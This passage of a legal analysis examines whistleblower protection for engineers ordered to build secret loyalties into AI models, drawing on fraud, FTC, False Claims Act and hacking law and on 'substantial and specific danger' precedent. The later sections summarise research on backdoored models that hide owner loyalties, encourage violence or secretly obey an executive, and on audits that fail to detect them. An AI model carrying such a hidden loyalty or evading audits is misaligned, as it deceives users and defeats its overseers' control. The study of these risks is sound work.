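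Together, these arguments make the silent case arguable. The proposed policy probably matters more to the engineer than it would to a company defending an FTC lawsuit. A court might well reject the FTC's theory, but it would be hard to call an engineer unreasonable for believing what the responsible agency had proposed.

### Wire fraud needs money or property

Wire fraud is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years in most cases. Prosecutors have to prove a scheme to defraud, an intent to defraud, a material falsehood, and the use of interstate electronic communications. The last element is easy to prove for an online AI service. The scheme must also be aimed at money or property, a requirement that many hidden loyalties would not meet.

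Two Supreme Court decisions set the limits of wire fraud here. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), prosecutors had convicted a Buffalo contractor who helped rig the bidding for a publicly funded project. They argued that he had deprived the organization awarding the work of information it needed to make a good economic decision. The Court unanimously rejected that theory because a right to valuable information is not a traditional property interest. Keeping users unaware of a model's bias is therefore not wire fraud in itself, even if the information would have been valuable to them.

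In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the wire fraud convictions of an industrial painting company and its project manager. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *No Loss, No Problem*, they made false statements to Pennsylvania's transportation department about their bids on two projects. The company claimed that it would buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, which in fact only passed the paperwork along. The defendants argued that the state had lost nothing, since the painting was satisfactory. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Upholds Wire Fraud Convictions, Says Economic Loss Not Required* (2025) quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's definition, under which a person commits fraud by using "a material misstatement to trick a victim into a contract" that requires the victim to hand over money or property. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States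 and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that victims may "nominally get their money's worth" and still suffer an injury, because they spent the money in reliance on lies.

In the shopping case, wire fraud is a strong fit if people pay $20 a month for the assistant because the company promised neutrality, and the executives knew the promise was false when they used it to sell subscriptions. That would be true even if the assistant was otherwise worth $20.

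Fraud is arguable but harder to prove if the assistant is free. Its users give the company their attention and some data, and it is doubtful that attention counts as property. But the bias is meant to sell vacuum cleaners, and the engineer could argue that the false promise of neutrality tricked buyers into paying for them. The company would answer that buyers received exactly the vacuum cleaner it described, and that it lied only about the adviser. That answer is weaker after *Kousisis*, because the Court did not require a loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that the lie was likely to affect the buyer's behavior and that money was "an object of the fraud", a limit that Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Broadens Wire Fraud Liability to Include Fraudulent Inducement* (2025) emphasizes.

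The case is weak if the company says nothing at all. Courts usually require a false statement, a misleading half-truth or active concealment, and a company has no general duty to tell customers everything about its product. The case would be stronger if the assistant were trained to deny its bias, for the reasons given above.

Wire fraud is a more useful basis than section 5 for an engineer who reports the order before the model is released. At that point the company may not have deceived anybody. Deception under section 5 requires something that is likely to mislead consumers, and an unreleased model isn't. The wire fraud statute covers a scheme whether or not it succeeds, and prosecutors can also charge a conspiracy. An early report of a section 5 violation might still be protected. The AI WPA refers to conduct that the worker reasonably believes "constitutes" a violation, which could mean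 that the violation must already exist. But the Labor Department's review board has read similar words in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to protect people who report a violation that is likely to happen.

A company that also misled its investors about the model could commit securities fraud, but that depends on what it told them.

### Selling the model to the government

The government case gives the engineer some of the best arguments, because federal vendors make written promises and the government pays them.

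The False Claims Act imposes civil liability on anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government, or uses a false record material to one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. An invoice with correct figures can still be false. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim may be misleading if it describes specific goods or services but omits that the vendor has broken an important requirement. The Court called the materiality test demanding, and said that if the government keeps paying after it learns of a breach, that is strong evidence that the breach wasn't material. A vendor hiding a loyalty in its model could not easily use that argument, because the agency wouldn't know about the breach.

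The engineer would still need a requirement that the vendor had broken. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that, according to Arnold & Porter, barred agencies from procuring models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order set out two principles for the language models that agencies buy, which are that models should answer factual questions truthfully and objectively, and that they should be neutral and nonpartisan, with developers not deliberately building in ideological judgments. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to collect basic documentation from vendors.

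The first principle is more useful in the government case. Favoring the owner's companies in a comparison of suppliers is commercial bias. It would be a stretch to call that ideological, and it is easier to describe it as a failure of truthfulness and objectivity.

The presidential order and the budget office's guidance tell agencies what to buy, but neither makes a biased model illegal. Their principles bind a vendor once they are in its contract. Breaching that contract doesn't automatically violate federal law, but it does if the vendor falsely certifies that its model complies, or requests payment while concealing a breach that would have mattered to the agency. The contract is therefore the first place for the engineer to look, and its terms would normally survive even if a later president withdrew the order.

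Other laws could apply even without an AI clause. It is a crime to knowingly make a material false statement to a federal agency, or to conceal a material fact from it by a trick or scheme. A vendor that gave a false assurance when an agency asked about bias would clearly be at risk. Federal purchasing rules have also long limited when contractors can evaluate their own offers, because their judgment is likely to be impaired. A model that compares suppliers and secretly favors its owner's companies creates a similar conflict of interest, although whether the vendor broke the rules would depend on what it had to disclose. *Kousisis* also involved false statements made to win government work.

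If the vendor gave the agency a written assurance of objectivity, the conduct closely fits both the False Claims Act and wire fraud. If the contract didn't address objectivity and nobody asked about it, the fit is arguable. The False Claims Act also bans retaliation, so an engineer in this position may already have some protection without the AI WPA. A person who sues under the Act on the government's behalf can also receive a share of the money recovered.

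### A chatbot with a political slant

The FTC's 2026 proposal addresses the politics case most directly, yet federal law is least likely to help in that case. One of the FTC's hypothetical examples is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct what its developer sees as "historical injustices". A company that trained a chatbot to misstate the facts of a lawsuit against its owner would be doing something comparable.

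But much of the slant in the politics case consists of emphasis, tone and opinion. A softened account of a lawsuit, for example, may contain no false sentences. Sayyed observes that the FTC could not establish a "best output" as fact for a judgment on a contested historical question, so departing from one can't be a false claim.

Applying federal law to such an order also raises a constitutional problem. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that choosing and arranging material for others to read is expression, and that the government may not correct private speech it considers skewed. The Court did not decide how this applies to training AI models, and Justice Barrett raised AI as an open question in a separate opinion. The ACLU (2026) told the FTC that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models as speech or editorial activity, but not others. A newspaper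 may favor its owner's candidate without telling readers why, and a company would argue that its chatbot may do the same.

The engineer's best reply is to separate the company's advertising from the chatbot's answers, because the government has much more freedom to punish a false claim about a product than a political opinion. If the company sold subscriptions with the words "We do not train our model to favor any candidate", the FTC could act against that claim without penalizing the chatbot's answers. The order would then arguably involve deception, and it may also involve wire fraud if people paid for the service. Both arguments are weak without such a promise. A slogan such as "truth-seeking AI companion" probably wouldn't be enough, since Sayyed counts it as puffery. Wire fraud also requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and a better reputation for the owner is neither.

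The FTC may be willing to test these limits. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment* notes that the agency made a similar argument in February 2026, when it warned Apple News about its selection of stories. Cato objects that the FTC is making itself an "arbiter of truth". Sayyed adds that nearly all of the FTC's examples of improper steering involve steering in the same political direction, which raises the suspicion that the agency is policing viewpoints. Both criticisms would help a company defend itself in court.

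Campaign finance law is of limited use here. Federal law bars corporations from giving money or anything else of value to candidates for federal office. Since *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), corporations may spend as much as they like on their own political speech, provided they don't coordinate it with a candidate. They must report some of this spending, but the main reporting duties apply to messages that expressly urge people to vote for or against someone. A chatbot that plays down a candidate's scandal isn't expressly urging anyone to vote a certain way. If the slant only protects the owner's reputation, no candidate is involved and campaign finance law doesn't apply.

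If a campaign asked the company to tilt its chatbot and the company agreed, the help might be an illegal corporate contribution. But the Federal Election Commission's rules on coordinated messages mainly cover paid advertising and mostly exclude what a company publishes on its own website. News and commentary are also exempt, though it's unclear whether a chatbot could qualify.

The commission dismissed a loosely similar complaint in January 2023. The Republican National Committee had alleged that Gmail's spam filter amounted to an illegal contribution to Democrats because it caught more Republican than Democratic fundraising messages. The commission accepted that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons and not to influence an election. An engineer with a written order to help a particular candidate would have the evidence of purpose that the Gmail complaint lacked. Campaign finance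 law is therefore a weak fit for the politics case as it stands, but it could arguably apply if a campaign was involved.

### Hacking law and the concealed-control case

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorized access when he took money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. His reason was improper, but he was entitled to use the database.

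Staff who carry out a leadership order are in an even safer legal position than that officer, because they are using their employer's computers to change their employer's model on its instructions. The Act also forbids causing damage to a computer without authorization, and its definition of damage includes harm to the integrity of a program or data, but here the company has authorized the change to its own model. The Act is therefore a weak fit for the shopping, politics and government cases.

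In the concealed-control case, the important computers belong to the customer, which has authorized its own staff to direct the model but not an executive at the developer. If the executive used the model to open the customer's files, that would closely resemble ordinary unauthorized access, despite the unusual tool. The developer's approval would be no defense, because the developer can't give permission on the customer's behalf.

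An engineer who reports the order before anyone has used the model that way has a harder case, because building secret access is not the same as using it. But the Act also covers attempts and conspiracies, so the engineer would want evidence that the executive intended to use the access, such as a message naming the customer. The developer might reply that the contract allows it to enter the system for maintenance or emergencies. Unless the contract does allow this, the Act arguably applies even before anyone uses the access. Wire fraud may be easier to charge if the developer sold the model by assuring the customer that only the customer's own staff could control it.

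### Company policies and state laws

An order may break the company's own rules without breaking any law. xAI said the May 2025 change to Grok's instructions violated its internal policies, but that alone would not make the change an AI violation. Many companies now publish documents on how their models should behave, and an engineer may know that the order contradicts one of them. If the company has told customers that it follows a policy, secretly departing from it may be deceptive under section 5. The engineer should therefore report the false public statement as well as the broken policy.

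A breach of state law alone would not count either, because the bill covers only federal law. This could exclude many violations. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have been passing or considering laws on AI safety, disclosure and discrimination faster than Congress has. A researcher who reported a breach of California's safety requirements could have no protection under the federal bill.

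The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, proposes extending "AI violation" to breaches of state law, but only where the law "relates to" building, deploying or using AI. Its proposal, which draws on its research with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), would also protect reports to state regulators and state attorneys general. AIWI cites as precedent the law that protects federal employees, which covers violations of "any law, rule, or regulation" without distinguishing between state and federal law. It concedes that protecting reports about state law through a federal statute raises some legal complications, but thinks the present text could leave workers with less protection under federal law than some states already give them.

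The change would help less with a hidden loyalty than one might expect. A company that deceives shoppers is most likely to break a state's general consumer protection statute, and it is unclear whether a law that never mentions AI "relates to" AI when applied to a chatbot. Many of those statutes also resemble section 5, so the engineer could usually report the same facts as a federal violation.

The amendment would matter more where a state has created a duty with no close federal equivalent. California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and forbids materially false statements about whether they are following it. A developer that promised in its framework to guard its models against secret tampering, then ordered its staff to tamper with one, could violate SB 53 even if no customer had read the framework or bought anything because of it. Under the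 bill as introduced, an engineer who reported only the state violation would have to show that the order also created a substantial and specific danger. An engineer in California could use the state's general whistleblower statute, which covers violations of both state and federal law. Bullock and Arnold regard that statute as the most important existing protection for workers at the leading AI companies.

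## Is a hidden loyalty a "substantial and specific danger"?

An engineer who can't connect the order to a breach of federal law may still be protected. The U.S. Senate bill's definition of "AI violation" also covers mishandling a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody broke a law. The concealed-control case has a good chance of meeting this standard. The shopping, politics and government cases usually don't, because slanted advice mostly harms people's finances or political judgment rather than their safety.

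Bullock and Arnold consider this the most important thing the bill does, because the law tends to lag behind new technology. When the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, it wasn't clear whether it was illegal, and by the time courts had decided, other sites with slightly different technology had raised the question again. In their AI example, a company releases a new model that can plan devastating cyberattacks, with safeguards that its staff think people can easily get around. The release may or may not be illegal, but it is obviously dangerous. A hidden loyalty, by contrast, is obviously dishonest and may well be illegal, but it is often less clear that it endangers anyone.

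### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Congress adopted it in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, and it is now part of the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers dangers "to public health or safety". Some private workers already have similar protection. Department of Energy contractors may not punish employees for disclosing a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety, under rules the department set out in a whistleblower decision (Department of Energy, 2025).

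Judges still quote two examples that a Senate committee gave in 1978 to explain "substantial and specific danger". The committee said the law would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who reported that a reactor had an inadequate cooling system, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who complained that the agency wasn't doing enough for the environment.

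Most of the case law comes from the Federal Circuit, an appeals court in Washington that heard nearly all of these cases for decades. Its decisions would not bind the Department of Labor or the other courts that would handle disputes under the AI WPA. But when Congress borrows a phrase that courts have already interpreted, judges usually assume it meant to borrow the interpretation too. Gitau and colleagues similarly note that the phrase has three decades of case law behind it.

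### What has qualified and what hasn't

The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, who was chief of the United States Park Police. In late 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer that her force had too little money and too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department put her on leave and later fired her. The board that hears federal employees' appeals treated her remarks as a disagreement about policy, which the law generally doesn't protect.

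The Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) sent the case back to the board, because a policy decision can also create a danger to the public. The court gave three factors for deciding whether a danger qualifies:

- how likely the harm is
- how soon it may occur
- what the consequences would be

Likelihood and timing affect whether the danger is specific, while the consequences affect whether it is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.

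When the case returned to the Federal Circuit, the court found in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) that at least one of Chambers's statements qualified. She had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The statement identified a serious harm and its cause, and the harm had already happened. But the court did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because a budget figure does not reveal a danger.

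A whistleblower doesn't have to wait for an accident. The court explained that successful cases had involved either actual past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". In one of its examples, a designer of soldiers' body armor complained that real mines were much more powerful than the ones the Army had told him to design for. He could explain exactly why soldiers who relied on the armor would be in grave danger.

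In *Richard D. Herman v. Dep't of Just* (1999), the Federal Circuit held that a speculative danger was neither substantial nor specific. Herman was the chief psychologist at a federal prison camp that had no suicide watch room, so it used one at a nearby military hospital under an informal agreement. He wrote a memo recommending a formal agreement or a new room. He didn't claim that the hospital's room was inadequate or that the hospital had ever turned anyone away. He worried that someone might have "dropped the ball" because the agreement was informal.

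A report of very serious harm can still fail the test if it is too general. Ruth Etzel, a pediatrician who ran the EPA's office for children's health, said on television in 2018 that the government had no intention of seriously tackling lead in children's environments, and that children would continue to be poisoned. She lost in the Federal Circuit (*Etzel v. EPA*, 2024) because she had not identified a particular failure in the agency's plans or a measure they should have included, although nobody disputed that lead seriously harms children.

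The Federal Circuit still applies the test this way. In *Duran v. DOJ*, decided in August 2026, a firearms and explosives investigator had questioned missing details in a colleague's inspection. She argued that badly stored explosives could have caused grave injury to the public, but the court called this a bare assertion and gave her no protection.

### How demanding is the test?

Bullock and Arnold think the bill "sensibly" limits its protection to substantial and specific dangers. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, and an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees take those secrets with impunity. They accept that, "for better or worse", the limit will probably exclude reports of highly speculative future harms.

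Supporters of wider protection emphasize the test's breadth. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up, and they contrast this with California's SB 53, which sets a numerical threshold. Gitau and colleagues call the older standard "demanding enough on its own" and oppose adding conditions.

These views are compatible because the test is fairly lenient about how severe the harm is but strict about how specific the danger is. In Chambers, an increase in traffic accidents was enough, while in Etzel, the poisoning of children was not. An engineer who has an order from leadership is well placed to be specific about the cause, since the engineer may know which model staff changed, whom it now favors and when the company plans to release it. Connecting those facts to a harm that the bill covers is harder.

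The wording of the report also matters. Expertise helps show that a worker's belief was reasonable, as it did for Chambers, but it can't make up for vagueness. Etzel lost even though the court was willing to assume that her expertise made her beliefs reasonable. An engineer who writes only that "this model is a threat to the public" could lose for the same reason. It would be much safer to name the model, describe what staff trained it to do, and explain who could get hurt.

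The AI WPA may be slightly broader than the older law, because it covers a danger that AI "may pose". An engineer could argue that this wording allows for more uncertainty about whether harm will follow. But the danger must still be "substantial and specific", and a court would probably hesitate to read "may" as overriding decades of decisions against speculative claims.

### What "national security" adds

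The older law covers only public health and safety, so its case law gives less guidance on the AI WPA's third protected interest, national security. The bill doesn't define the term. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the Supreme Court interpreted it in a law that let agencies summarily dismiss employees, and limited it to activities directly concerned with the nation's safety, as opposed to its general welfare. That law served a very different purpose, and a court might read a law protecting workers more generously. But *Cole* would still make it harder to argue that anything bad for the country is a danger to national security.

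Federal employees with security concerns have had to present them as concerns about public safety. In *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015), an air marshal had revealed that the Transportation Security Administration was removing marshals from some flights to save money. The Supreme Court ruled for him, but the dispute was about whether the law had specifically prohibited his disclosure, so the Court didn't have to decide how likely an attack was or how soon it might happen.

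Another apparent security case was mostly about ordinary safety. Julie Johnston, a safety manager in the Energy Department office that transports nuclear weapons, objected to a plan to give safety duties to people without adequate training. In 2008 the Federal Circuit allowed her case to proceed. The court later wrote in *Etzel* that the danger she had identified was that people could be seriously injured in training exercises, although Courthouse News described the case as one about keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists.

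The most useful case for the AI WPA is the Federal Circuit's *Standley v. MSPB* (2017). Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the Energy Department, worked on satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. When his supervisor considered ending the funding for a new sensor, Standley argued that the country could lose its ability to detect nuclear explosions, which endangered the public. The appeals board agreed that weaker detection could affect public safety. But it found that Standley had not shown how likely the harm was, and it saw only a possibility "at an undefined point in the future". The court found no error in this, though Standley had not challenged those findings.

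Under the AI WPA, Standley could easily have shown that his concern was about national security. He would probably still have lost, because he would have needed evidence of how likely the harm was, which he lacked. The third interest widens the range of harms that count, but a worker still has to show that the danger is substantial and specific.

That may be harder to show for national security than for road safety. Chambers could point to accidents that had already happened. A spy who copies secret files may leave no trace, and the government may classify any evidence that exists. An engineer at an AI company may know exactly how a model works without knowing what a military customer uses it for. A sensible court would take this into account, since the test for reasonable belief depends on what the employee could readily find out, but no court has yet decided how to do so under this bill.

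### The shopping case

If the assistant secretly favors the owner's vacuum cleaners, some buyers will pay too much or get a worse product. This harm is likely and may start on the day of release. But losing money is not a danger to safety or health, even when it happens to millions of people. The engineer's report would almost certainly fail this part of the definition, even if it succeeded as a report of deceptive advertising.

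The answer could change if the assistant recommends products that people rely on to stay safe. Suppose the owner also makes carbon monoxide alarms, and the company's tests show that the alarms often fail to go off. Training the assistant to rank them first would expose more families to poisoning. The case would resemble one the court describes in *Etzel*, where a worker reported that a named doctor was prescribing a hepatitis C treatment for longer than recommended. The worker could identify both the improper practice and the extra risk of side effects.

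The engineer would need evidence that the bias makes people less safe. If the owner's alarms work as well as any others, the bias takes some sales from rival manufacturers but endangers nobody. If the alarms are faulty, an assistant with several million users might make a death likely even if it led only a few families to buy one. Chambers's disclosure also concerned a risk spread over many people, since nobody could have known in advance which drivers would crash.

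Timing also matters, because a court could easily call the danger speculative if the company is testing the bias in a research model it doesn't plan to sell. The harm is close if the company is about to release the assistant.

### The politics case

A chatbot that softens its account of a lawsuit against its owner, or of a scandal involving a candidate the owner supports, may badly damage public debate, but that damage is hard to fit under any of the three interests. Misinformation about a candidate doesn't threaten anyone's physical safety or health. The best argument is that secretly influencing elections threatens national security, since the government has long described foreign election interference that way. But a domestic company favoring its owner's candidate is not a foreign government, and under a narrow reading like the one in *Cole*, harm to democracy would probably count as harm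 to the general welfare rather than national security.

The argument could be much stronger if the owner had instead agreed to slant the chatbot for a foreign intelligence service, because the engineer could then describe a specific threat to national security. It would help to know which service was involved, what it wanted users to believe, and whether government officials or soldiers used the chatbot.

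The content of the answers could also make the case fit the definition. Suppose the owner's chemical plant has contaminated a town's water, and staff train the chatbot to play down the leak to protect the owner's reputation. Residents who ask whether the water is safe would get a misleading answer, and some would drink it. That is a danger to public health with an identifiable cause, place and group of victims.

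The chatbot might also encourage violence. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained experimental models to encourage users who already held extreme views to commit political violence, sabotage or other acts that would benefit a particular politician. The models otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. A company that ordered something similar for a public chatbot would create an obvious danger to public safety. But the order in the politics case is only to flatter the owner or the owner's allies, and a report that it might someday lead to violence would be much like Herman's concern that someone might drop the ball.

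### The government case

A federal agency that receives a slanted comparison of suppliers usually wastes money as a result. The law for federal employees protects disclosures of gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds and abuse of authority, as categories separate from dangers to health and safety. The AI WPA leaves out all three. A court would therefore have good reason not to treat wasted money as a "danger", because Congress explicitly protected reports of waste in the law for federal employees but not in this one.

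The result depends heavily on what the agency is buying. If it is choosing office furniture, the engineer has almost no chance. If the Army is using the model to compare suppliers of body armor, and the model hides poor test results for armor made by one of the owner's companies, the engineer's case is very close to the designer's in *Chambers*. Soldiers could die relying on armor that was worse than the Army believed. The same reasoning would apply if a veterans' hospital system were choosing medical devices or an aviation regulator were comparing safety equipment.

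The company's best response would be that the model only gives advice, and that Army officials would read the test reports, ask other experts and make their own decision. The more independent checks there are between the model's answer and the purchase, the weaker the engineer's claim becomes. *Standley* partly supports this argument because several agencies had a say in whether to fund the sensor, but the court mentioned this mainly to show that Standley had a policy dispute.

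The engineer could reply that checks are less useful when nobody knows there is anything to check for. This reply would be convincing if the officials relied on the model's summaries of the test reports and rarely read the originals. It would be less convincing if the agency were only testing the model alongside its usual process, because the model's bias would not yet affect what the agency bought.

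### The concealed-control case

The concealed-control case is the strongest because the model can do more than influence someone's decision. Suppose it decides who can enter a nuclear plant's control network, and it will secretly let in anyone chosen by an executive at the developer. The plant's operators wrongly believe they control access. The danger has a definite location, a known cause and potentially terrible consequences. It also concerns public safety and national security, so the engineer wouldn't have to depend on how a court interprets the newer term.

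The company would argue that nothing bad has happened and nothing will. The executive might have wanted the access only for emergencies, and might never use it. On this view, the engineer, like Herman and Standley, has reported a possibility rather than a danger.

The engineer has a good answer, which is that the security system already has a defect and somebody deliberately put it there. Herman did not identify anything wrong with the suicide watch room, and Standley was worried about the loss of funding for a future sensor. The closest comparison is the Senate committee's nuclear engineer, who could report an inadequate cooling system without waiting for the reactor to overheat. The executive also went to some trouble to get secret access, which suggests an intention to use it.

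Several facts could still weaken the claim. A court would first ask what the model protects. A model that controls access to a retailer's sales figures does security-critical work for the retailer, but a break-in would not endanger the public. It could if the model guarded weapons designs or a city's water treatment plant.

It also matters whether the executive can reach the model. Many sensitive networks have no connection to the internet. If the executive would have to type the secret instruction on a terminal inside a guarded building, the chance of harm is much lower, unless the executive has an accomplice there or could slip the instruction into a document that the model will read. It would also help the company if the model can only recommend letting someone in and a security officer has to approve each request, because the hidden loyalty may then not be enough to get anyone in.

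Finally, the engineer has a better case if the model is already in use or will be soon, because the danger is then near-term. If the developer has only discussed the idea, or has no customer for the model, a court might conclude that the engineer reported too early. This is a problem because the best time to stop a hidden loyalty is before anyone depends on the model. Evidence of a planned customer and a delivery date could help an engineer who wants to report at that stage.

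### Would an audit catch it first?

Harm is also less likely if someone would find the hidden loyalty before it did any damage. Recent research makes it difficult for a company to rely on the argument that its customers test every model, and so would find the loyalty and refuse to use the model.

Lamerton and Roger trained their models in three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and then tried to expose the loyalty from the outside by questioning the models directly, writing the beginnings of answers for them to continue, and having an automated auditor hold long conversations with them. When the testers didn't know which politician the models favored, five standard techniques found nothing, even if the testers knew what kind of user would set off the behavior. Once they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time on one model, and many others still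 found nothing.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model read samples of the data and rate how worrying each conversation was. When one in eight conversations had been planted, five of the seven with the worst rating were among them. Seven is a small sample, but a single planted conversation would be enough for investigators to start asking questions. Customers and outside auditors usually can't see a developer's training data, but employees often can.

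A broader test gave somewhat more encouraging results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret loyalties. The models mostly didn't admit to the behavior when asked. An AI investigator talked to each model and then made 10 guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat, and in 58% with the best additional tool. These rates are averages over all the behaviors, and some, such as flattery, are easy to notice in ordinary conversation, so the rate for a well-hidden loyalty could be much lower.

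Access to a model's internal workings can help auditors find hidden behavior, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Lamerton and Roger note that researchers led by Samuel Marks found a hidden objective in 2025 by examining a model's internals, while direct questioning failed under realistic conditions. In *AuditBench*, however, the investigator did best with tools that used only the model's answers. Both 2026 papers indicate that a developer who tries to hide a behavior can make audits less reliable.

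These results may understate what auditors can do now, because the investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and much more capable models are now available. But developers can use better models too, and an auditor who can't see the training data and doesn't know whom to suspect still has a difficult task.

The research helps the engineer most in the concealed-control case and in the versions of the other cases that involve health or safety. It supports the claim that a dangerous loyalty would probably get past a customer's tests and stay in place for a long time. It doesn't help with the ordinary shopping case, because being hard to detect doesn't make a preference for the owner's vacuum cleaners more dangerous.

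The company could also use the same research to argue that a hidden loyalty may not work as intended. Lamerton and Roger's three main models showed the trained behavior in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, and less reliably when an automated auditor ran the conversation. If staff haven't managed to carry out an order to build in a hidden loyalty, the company can say the danger is still hypothetical. The engineer's best evidence would therefore be the company's own test results, especially if they show the model obeying the executive and hiding this from the customer.

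## Has a company "failed to respond" when its own leaders gave the order?

The AI WPA protects reports of "any failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an engineer must show such a failure as well as showing that a hidden loyalty endangers the public. If the company's leaders created the danger themselves, a report that the engineer makes after they have refused to change course probably meets this condition, but an earlier report is riskier.

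### What the wording leaves open

The U.S. Senate bill doesn't define "respond" or "appropriately", or specify whose failure counts. Bullock and Arnold take it to be the company's, and Gitau and colleagues take it to be the employer's. That is the natural assumption, but the bill's phrase "any failure" is broader and could include a failure by one executive, or by an outside firm that the developer hired to do its post-training.

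An executive might give the order for personal benefit and hide it from the board. Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its senior officers know, but they sometimes make an exception for an officer who was working entirely against the company. If the law counts only the company's failure to respond, its lawyers could use that exception to argue that the company had no chance to respond. They couldn't argue that about the executive, who knew about the order from the start.

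The bill also doesn't say how long a delay must last to count as a failure to respond. The words "may pose" are of limited help because they only allow the harm to lie in the future. The failure to respond must already have happened, or the engineer must reasonably believe that it has. How long a company can take would depend on the danger. A week's delay would more likely count as a failure if the model already guards a power plant than if it is a research model with no customers.

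Nothing in the bill requires a worker to warn the company before going to the government. Legislatures usually state such a rule explicitly when they want one, as New York did. Its whistleblower law generally requires workers to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer first, but excuses those who reasonably believe that their supervisor already knows about the problem and won't correct it. It is less clear whether the company must have learned of the danger some other way. Saying that a company failed to respond to a danger it had never heard of sounds odd, but it may be fair if the company was ignorant only because it ran no safety tests.

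The standard for an "appropriate" response is the vaguest part. A court might look at what other developers do, or at the company's own safety policies. A post on the CITP Blog argues that Congress should expand the definition of "AI violation" to cover an employer's failure to follow its internal safety and security protocols. Even under the current wording, such a failure would be useful evidence that the company's response was inadequate.

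A company's response to a hidden loyalty is easier to judge than most. Nobody knows how to make a leading model completely safe from misuse, so sensible people can disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. But a company that deliberately trained a loyalty into a model can go back to an earlier version, or at least tell the customer. If it did neither, its response would be hard to call appropriate under any standard.

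### Can leaders fail to respond to a danger they created?

The engineer would argue that people who deliberately create a danger and conceal it have failed to respond to it appropriately. A factory manager who disconnects a fire alarm and tells nobody, for example, has both caused a danger and done nothing about it. Similarly, under American tort law, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm generally has a duty to take reasonable care to prevent that harm.

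The company would argue that someone can fail to "respond" to a danger only after learning of it and having a chance to deal with it. On this reading, an engineer's report is premature if no one has first raised the problem with the leadership. The company could add that AI developers create nearly all the dangers the bill covers, so if creating a danger counted as failing to respond to it, the condition would exclude almost nothing.

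The engineer has the better argument. The condition would still exclude dangers that a company has found and is handling properly, which probably describes many of the risks that its safety staff work on. Executives who ordered a secret means of control also don't need anyone to tell them that it exists. And if a failure could occur only after someone had warned the company, the bill wouldn't protect the warning itself. The company could fire the engineer for raising the problem with a supervisor, on the ground that there was not yet any failure to report. That would be a strange result, because the bill expressly protects internal reports, including those to a colleague with authority to "discover" the misconduct. (Those words closely follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the drafters may not have considered how they fit with this condition.)

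The company's argument is more convincing if its leaders didn't think they were doing anything dangerous. An executive who sincerely regarded secret access as an emergency override, for example, would know about the access but not the risk, and would learn something new from the engineer's objection.

### How the engineer's position changes over time

Suppose a developer has agreed to supply a model that will control access to a city water treatment plant's computers starting June 1. On March 2, an executive orders staff to train the model to follow the executive's secret instructions over the plant operators' instructions.

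An engineer who writes to a federal agency that afternoon has an arguable claim at best. The phrase "may pose" helps the engineer, since there is a real customer and a delivery date. But nobody has changed the model, and the executive could withdraw the order the next morning. The engineer's best evidence of a failure to respond is the instruction to keep the access secret, because it suggests leadership doesn't intend to warn anyone. A court that required notice would probably reject the claim, but one that followed the Labor Department's review board, which has protected early reports of corporate fraud, might be more lenient.

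Training begins on March 16. The claim is somewhat stronger because the leadership has had two weeks to reconsider and has gone ahead. Early test results showing that the model obeys the executive would make the danger more concrete. But the company can still say that nobody has objected.

On March 23 the engineer objects in writing to a supervisor and explains how the access could let an intruder tamper with the water supply. The objection carries some risk, since the company could claim that it came before any failure to respond. But it mostly solves the problem of notice for any later report. If the leadership replies that training will continue, the engineer can reasonably believe that it has failed to respond, and a report to an agency the next day has a strong claim to protection. If no one replies, more time must pass before the silence amounts to a failure. If the supervisor asks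 for a week to investigate, an engineer who waits the week will have a stronger claim than one who goes to the agency the next morning.

On April 6 the leadership announces a review. The executive who gave the order picks the reviewer, who spends two days reading documents, doesn't test the model, and concludes that the access is a sensible precaution. The company can now say it responded, so the dispute moves to whether the response was appropriate. This may leave the engineer worse off than a flat refusal would have. Bullock and Arnold evidently don't think a whistleblower should lose protection because of a token response, since the company in their cyberattack example adds flimsy safeguards and publicly misrepresents its test results.

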